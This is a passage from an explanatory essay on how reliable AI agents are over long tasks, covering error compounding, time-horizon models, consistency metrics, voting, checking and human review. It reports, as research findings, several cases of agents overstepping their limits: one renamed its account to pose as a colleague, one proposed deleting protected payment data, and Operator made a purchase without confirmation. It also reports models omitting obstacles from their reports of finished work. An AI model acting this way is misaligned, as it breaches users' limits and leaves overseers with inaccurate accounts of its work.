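| Every model that must answer everything is wrong somewhere | Computation | Declining to answer |
| Some tasks need more operations than a fixed budget allows | Computation | A larger budget, or an approximate answer |
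| A transformer can't follow every long chain of changes in a single token | Architecture, if the usual conjecture holds | Writing out the steps or running code |
| Early models failed on disguised Blocksworld | Training recipe, since overcome | Strong results from reasoning models |
| Pretrained models guess at rare facts | Training recipe | Later training that rewards declining |
| Smaller models reason badly about all possible plans | Probably training recipe | Unknown for the strongest models |
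| Reasoning models collapsed on larger puzzles in 2025 | Mostly engineering | Longer plans from newer models, and code |

The table lists only one limit of the architecture, and it applies to a single token. Training overcame the planning failures that looked most like limits of the architecture, first with the new method behind o1-preview and since then mostly with more of the same training.

### The mathematics of 2026

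Planning puzzles have known methods of solution, so a model that solves one may have seen something similar. That is much harder to believe of a famous open problem. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came in July 2026, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers.

Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, has checked some of the year's other proofs. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes two AI solutions that OpenAI released in November. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean accepted that proof. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers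 say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model also produced new results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with proofs checked in Lean.

These results refute the claim that language models can only retrieve and adapt solutions that people have already written, since nobody had written these solutions before. They are also strong evidence against the view that the collapse on Apple's puzzles revealed a general barrier to reasoning. Finally, they weaken the case for using the Sikkas' argument to predict which difficult tasks agents will fail at, because a proof can take an enormous search to find but is quick to check.

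The theorems still stand. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, and solving a few famous problems doesn't contradict that. The limit on what a transformer can do in one token isn't contradicted either, because the models reached those results through long reasoning. That limit rests on a conjecture, though, and AI has begun to overturn conjectures about what is hard to compute. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard ones with a proof that an Anthropic model produced. The improvement is tiny, lowering one running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992, and it doesn't affect the conjecture about transformers.

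The year's successes strengthen Kambhampati's case for sound checkers. Lean is the kind of checker he recommends, and it makes an unreliable model safe to use for proofs. If a model produces a thousand bad proofs and one good one, Lean rejects the bad ones and mathematicians keep the good one. The successes therefore show how good a model's best attempt can be but little about its typical attempt, which matters more for an agent that may get only one attempt, such as one that pays a supplier.

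Developers are starting to use the same method on ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Such a proof covers only the properties someone has stated. For example, an agent could prove that the shop's delivery-date function never crashes, and the couriers could still get the wrong schedule.

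## Whether small errors add up until long tasks fail

Autoregressive language models produce text one token at a time. In a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", LeCun argued that every token carries some chance of error, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. People now apply the same argument to agents, which have to build on the steps they have already taken in a long task.

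If an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At a step accuracy of 99%, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks, and about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps.

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

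n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the lengths at higher success rates.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same arithmetic can be a reason for optimism. Raising the per-step success rate, p, from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of single questions, but it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Developers could see smaller and smaller gains on short tests while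 the tasks their agents can finish keep getting much longer.

LeCun is right that any fixed error rate ruins a long enough task. But people make mistakes too, so the formula alone can't explain why an agent fails at a task that a person finishes. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects errors. Either the agent must make mistakes more often than the person, or one of those assumptions must be false.

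### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Apart from the two smallest, the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when answering without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that kept getting more than about 95% of turns right would have done better, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate along the way.

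To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When they filled it with correct totals, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text wasn't causing their errors. When the researchers put wrong totals in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they added more. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger didn't help. Pretraining teaches models to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

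Training models to reason stopped self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Qwen3's reasoning models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely ones, or because these models work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason. Self-conditioning therefore looks like a limit of older training methods that developers have largely overcome, at least on simple tasks.

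Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single answer. Without it, even the largest models managed no more than six additions at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Office work is much harder than these sums because the agent also has to choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary for long tasks but not sufficient. Their results show that a model can fail at a long task even when it can do every step, and they explain the collapse on Apple's puzzles this way.

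### When mistakes can be repaired

In most of the work agents do, one error doesn't ruin the task. A coding agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the error rate that matters is:

(1 − p)(1 − c)

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and 90% of its errors are caught and fixed, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. The longest task it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many, and may be easier to do, for instance by writing more tests.

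In practice, repairs take extra steps, in which the agent can make new errors. False alarms can also lead it to undo correct work, as GPT-4 did with its graph colourings. If the agent has already sent a payment to the wrong supplier, it may notice the mistake too late to fix it.

Agents are also likely to catch the easy errors first. The shop's test exposes a typo in the delivery-date function at once, but rerunning it won't reveal that the correction breaks the courier schedule. If nine in ten of the agent's errors are typos and the rest are misunderstandings of this kind, the test can raise c to at most 90%.

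### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports using GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. On short answers, the model made roughly one error per 1,000 moves. At that rate, pⁿ, the chance of making every move correctly, is less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

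Their harness made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The request left out the rest of the history, so a string of old mistakes couldn't lead the model to make new ones. The harness repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.

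In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer then wins by k votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole million-step task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A billion-step task would need a lead of only four votes to succeed as often. Asking for many moves per request would cost far more, because long answers rarely match exactly.

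The run shows that a weak model can complete a very long task if the harness corrects its errors as it goes. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step, which was true here. When the researchers ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

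Voting on each move didn't fix the errors in Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the model o4-mini made most moves almost perfectly but got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It kept giving the same wrong answer on those moves, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Even with the strategy in the prompt, the step-by-step method failed on puzzles with more than 11 checkers a side (11 a side takes 143 moves).

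Pushkin and Abbé solved this by giving the model a little more context. When the votes on a move were split, the harness had the model work out the next eight moves, so it could notice if a bad move led to a contradiction. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves. They also found that different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might help too.

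Some real work can be split up like this, but only if somebody knows the steps in advance, each step needs only a little information, and a program can compare the answers before any of them takes effect. Copying figures from a million invoices into a database would qualify, as would converting old records to a new format. The shop's repair wouldn't, because the agent can't tell what to do next until it has read the file. A request that included only one function would also leave out the couriers, and two correct repairs might look so different that a program couldn't count them as votes for the same answer. Working out the steps is a large part of most office projects, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to automate it.

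### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's tests, in which agents do real software tasks. Such tasks have no standard step, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time, as METR does. He supposed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. If h is the 50% time horizon and t the length of the task, then:

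probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task, its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

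Ord's model did fairly well when he checked it against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it has done worse since. METR's figures for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Opus 4.6 from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR |
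|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Nearly 4 hours | A little over 1 hour |

Some of the gap comes from the way METR calculates horizons. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and on that curve a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. When a model does fail a few of these, the best fit is a flatter curve, with a lower 80% horizon and a higher 50% one. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from a 50% horizon of 9 hours, so most of the gap disappears.

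The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of "80% success". One is an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates. The other is an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random, which is harder to reach because a few very hard tasks pull the average down. A company that gives an agent whatever work comes in should care more about the second.

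Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machines fail:

probability of success = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. That puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 21 minutes, close to METR's figure of 25.

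In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicted, and worse on short ones. He also notes that a person would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon. Hamilton suggests this is because people are better at correcting their errors. Ord had raised another explanation in the original paper, which is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and some people are more skilled than others. Averaging over them produces a failure rate that falls as a task goes on, even if the rate is constant for each person on each task. So these curves don't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working.

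METR's data also can't establish how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is only a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

### Where long runs go wrong

Success rates don't show how a run failed, so several research groups have looked at the runs themselves. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Under pⁿ, the largest drop would come first if every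 stage added the same number of steps. The stages weren't equal, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that agents cope until a task becomes too complicated to keep track of.

Bad plans, lost information and forgotten instructions caused many of the failures. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the part of a database that holds payments. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its context window. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their data can't establish that, since they tested only models from 2025.

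Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in total. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 51% on tasks of half an hour to two hours, and stayed about the same on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than pⁿ because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. They assume that the half-hour-to-two-hour tasks have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. By pⁿ, Qwen3 30B's success rate should then have fallen from 76% to 33%, but it fell to 22%. DeepSeek V3's should have fallen from 93% to 74%, but it fell only to 85%. Stronger models may repair more of their mistakes, although the fourfold figure is rough.

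Scores fell much more with task length for some kinds of work than for others. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. A task that takes a person a long time can therefore take an agent only a few steps, which leaves fewer chances for error.

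Agents also failed sooner on long tasks. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as more evidence that one error leads to another. But errors have had little time to build up during the first part, so a simpler explanation is that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

No single formula covers all these results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on them. It also finds that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

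*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how errors persist. It describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An agent with a 1% error rate per step might make no further mistakes in those 81 turns and still fail, because everything it did depended on the earlier ones.

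Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The error that led to the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 42% of runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had enough information to make a better one, and in 26% an agent had made something up. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept its false belief.

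These runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents repair their errors and succeed. Claude labelled the runs, and no person has yet fully checked a sample of the labels. In 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. A simple text search, which didn't depend on Claude, found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so a benchmark would count a software fault as an agent's mistake.

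The researchers also judged that a separate model reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and that a fixed statement of the task, written at the start, could have caught it in 67%. If the separate model caught 74% of the errors that now survive, pⁿ implies that agents could do tasks nearly four times as long. But nobody has rerun these agents with the safeguards in place. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state, a common way to recover from software faults, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

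## Whether more capable agents are more reliable agents

A company that uses an agent to answer refund requests needs it to get the same kind of request right every time. An average success rate doesn't show whether it will. For example, two agents can both average 80% when one has an 80% chance of success on every task and the other always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

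Two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Over eight attempts, the erratic agent almost always succeeds at least once, but it succeeds all eight times on only 17% of tasks. The steady agent scores 80% on both measures.

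Which agent is better depends on the job. If a program can check whether a result is correct, as Lean can with proofs, the erratic agent is more useful because it only has to succeed once. The company would prefer the steady agent for refunds, because it can find out which requests that agent gets wrong and send them to a person.

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. On the shop requests, GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25%. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task a few more times than k and count the sets of k runs in which every run succeeds. If five of six runs succeed, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the failure, so pass^4 is 33%, although pass@4 is 100%.

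### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long measured more than average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) does the same for AI agents. The paper first came out in February, and the final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The agents were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 26 airline requests from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. They ran each task five times, then tested the agents again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

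The twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of runs that succeed on each task, p̂, and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The table gives the combined results for both benchmarks from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

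| Dimension | Metric | Range over 15 agents | Least accurate agent (16.7%) | Most accurate agent (80.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55–0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | Same use of time and money | 0.68–0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
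| Robustness | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Predictability | Calibration: confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | Discrimination: more confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the two | 0.43–0.84 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
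| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of the violations | 0.39–0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

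Their main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The kind of work matters too. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench's airline requests, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and 0.61 on GAIA, where it has many more ways to go about a task on the open web.

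Calibration and safety improved most over the two years, while outcome consistency and discrimination improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### What the reliability scores can and can't show

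The main finding depends partly on what "reliability" means. In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns how it fails. They designed the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the scores. But someone who uses an agent cares about both, and an agent with 16.7% accuracy can score 0.80 on outcome consistency because that metric gives a perfect score for failing every time.

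Measured by pass^k, however, the more capable agent is far more reliable. The most accurate agent had an accuracy of 80.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.85 over five runs of each task, which implies that it succeeded all five times on between 61% and 75% of tasks. For the least accurate agent, the same calculation gives at most about 10%.

Two of the predictability scores, calibration and Brier, can rise just because accuracy does. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get scores equal to its accuracy on both, so if its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, both scores would too, although the agent would be no better at recognizing its failures. Discrimination scores avoid this problem, and they are poor. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, which means that, given one of its successes and one of its failures, it was more confident about the success 54% of the time, compared with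 50% for guessing.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. They note that if the trend in the first version of their paper continued in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect reliability score in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, will be as hard to achieve as the last.

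A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, objects to giving the metrics equal weight, since a bank would care more about broken rules than about varying costs. It adds that some metrics may measure the same thing, and that the safety scores depend on an AI judge whose reliability nobody has established. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the study that AI would spread slowly, and the result fits that view. To guard against bias, the team chose its metrics before running the experiments.

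The general trend held after the researchers corrected two serious faults in the first version. Their original formula for outcome consistency scored every task with mixed results as 0, even one with four successes out of five. On GAIA, some agents had found the answers online, and the harness had left other copies where agents could reach them.

The study is also narrow. It uses one harness for each benchmark, and neither is a commercial product such as Codex or Claude Code. The newest models it tests are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8 or anything released since, such as the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, so it is weak evidence about the agents people use now.

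### Easy questions, answered sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models more simply, without tools or long tasks. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

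The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 86% on the 16-answer test. The table includes some of the older models that Kelly and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Whole family right, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 89.4% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
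| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 92.2% | 73.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It managed 92% because its mistakes were nearly always on the same few questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, often got a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Across all 18 models, questions that a model never got right accounted for about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test, and questions with mixed results accounted for the other half.

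The comparison between old and new models isn't entirely fair, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of mid-2026 models got wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in that group. But both versions of Claude Fable in the table came out after the researchers had finished the questions, and the newer one scored 24 percentage points higher than the older one on the 16-answer test. Inconsistency that shrinks this much from one version to the next is unlikely to come from a limit of the architecture.

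The questions also weren't trivial for people. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right without calculators or other tools, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score on the full set. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

Visual errors, in which the models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of their wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the 16-answer test rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. These errors matter most for agents that work from screenshots, and less for coding agents that read text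 files.

### When the agent doesn't mention a problem

An agent can become more consistent and still get worse in another way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

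In the shop, for example, the agent might look for the courier schedule, fail to find it, repair the delivery dates anyway and report that it has finished. The owner would have no reason to check the couriers. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the owner could have supplied it in a minute.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, which makes them look like an engineering problem. But a developer who uses the model in another harness has to know about the problem and write similar instructions.

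### Voting

Developers can also use voting on whole tasks as well as single steps. With five attempts at each task, a majority vote would raise the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to at least 94%, at five times the cost. The steady agent would stay at 80%, because it makes the same mistake every time.

The best models now gain little from voting on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries, so even a perfect method of choosing among its four answers would have gained only a tenth of a percentage point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, had more to gain, with 69% right on one try and 84% right at least once in four.

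Combining models from different companies doesn't always help either. On one question about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed, though few failed the other three questions in its family. Several models can also misread a request in the same way. If the shop's owner never mentions the couriers, five agents may all break the schedule and agree that the repair is correct.

### Independent checking

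A separate model or program can also check the work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 800 right. If the checker catches 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones, it approves 780 answers, of which 20 are wrong. That is an error rate of about 2.6%, down from 20% without the checker. The company has to pay for 1,000 checks and deal with 220 rejected answers, 40 of which were right.

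Those figures hold only if the checker catches the agent's mistakes as well as it did in testing. If both are language models and both misread the same picture, the checker will approve the error. A check that uses different evidence is safer. For example, the payment software can compare each refund with the amount the customer paid and reject any that is larger. This adds almost no expense and stops one kind of financial error that Rabanser and colleagues looked for, but it wouldn't stop a refund of the right size that the airline's policy forbids.

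### Declining when unsure

An agent could also decline the tasks it is likely to get wrong. To do this, it needs good discrimination, the ability to tell those tasks from the ones it is likely to get right. That ability has improved little, and good calibration can't replace it. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which tasks to decline.

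On GAIA, most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested would have been somewhat more accurate if they had skipped the tasks they were least confident about. On the airline requests, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 would have gained even modestly. For most of the others, using confidence to choose which requests to hand over would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The agents gave their confidence ratings after finishing, so in real use they might already have issued a wrong refund.

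Models also differ in how often they express doubt when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read the failed answers, and it found doubts or alternatives in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge, from Google, found smaller differences in the same order. The researchers didn't check correct answers for doubt, so Anthropic's models may also express more doubt when they are right.

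Poor discrimination could come from how models are trained, like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues studied. Their scoring rule, which subtracts points for wrong answers, would reward models for recognizing which of their answers are likely to be wrong. If discrimination stayed poor after developers had trained models with this rule on long tasks, it would look like a deeper problem.

### Handing work to a person

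Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes largely because a programmer reviews the code before using it. Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. If a task takes a person t minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p and a review takes r minutes, the company saves time when:

r + (1 − p)t < t, or r < pt

If a reviewer catches every failure and then does the task from scratch, an agent that is right 90% of the time cuts a 30-minute task to an average of 13 minutes when each review takes 10 minutes. If the review takes 25 minutes, the average is 28, and the agent is barely worth using. Reviewing a long legal analysis can take nearly as long as writing it, so a higher success rate may save little time until a company trusts the agent enough to review less.

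Reviewers also miss things. Someone who has approved 99 correct refunds in a row may not read the next one carefully, so people may become worse at catching errors as agents make fewer of them. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final message won't learn about an obstacle that the message leaves out.

A company can avoid relying on the agent's judgment by setting a fixed rule, such as sending every refund above $500 to a supervisor. This works even if the agent can't tell when it is wrong, though it doesn't limit how many smaller mistakes the agent can make. The software has to enforce the rule. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. If the payment tool itself had required the user's approval, the agent couldn't have skipped that step.

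## Tool use, and agents that cannot separate instructions from data

When a language model uses a payment tool, it writes a request that ordinary software either carries out or rejects. That software can therefore require approval before it sends any money. Errors can occur at several points between the request and the result, and a better model would prevent only some of them.

### How a tool call goes wrong

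Suppose a customer tells the shop that a parcel arrived broken, and the agent that answers has a refund tool. The prompt describes the tool's name, its purpose and its arguments, here an order number and an amount. If the description doesn't say whether the amount is in dollars or cents, the agent may refund a hundred times too much. Leaving out less obvious details also causes mistakes. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) made some simulated tools fail, and agents repeated an action by mistake in 22% of runs. When the statements about delays were removed from the tools' descriptions, they did so in 34%.

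Next, the model decides whether it needs a tool, which one to use and what arguments to give it. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failures become more common as the number and variety of tools grow. Agents invent functions and values, leave out necessary calls or make the same call twice.

The harness then checks the request and runs it. It can reject a misspelt argument, or a word where a number belongs, and prompt the model to try again. But another customer's order number will pass this check.

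Finally, the harness adds the tool's output to the prompt, and the model has to interpret it. An empty list of orders might mean the customer never bought anything, or that the search failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

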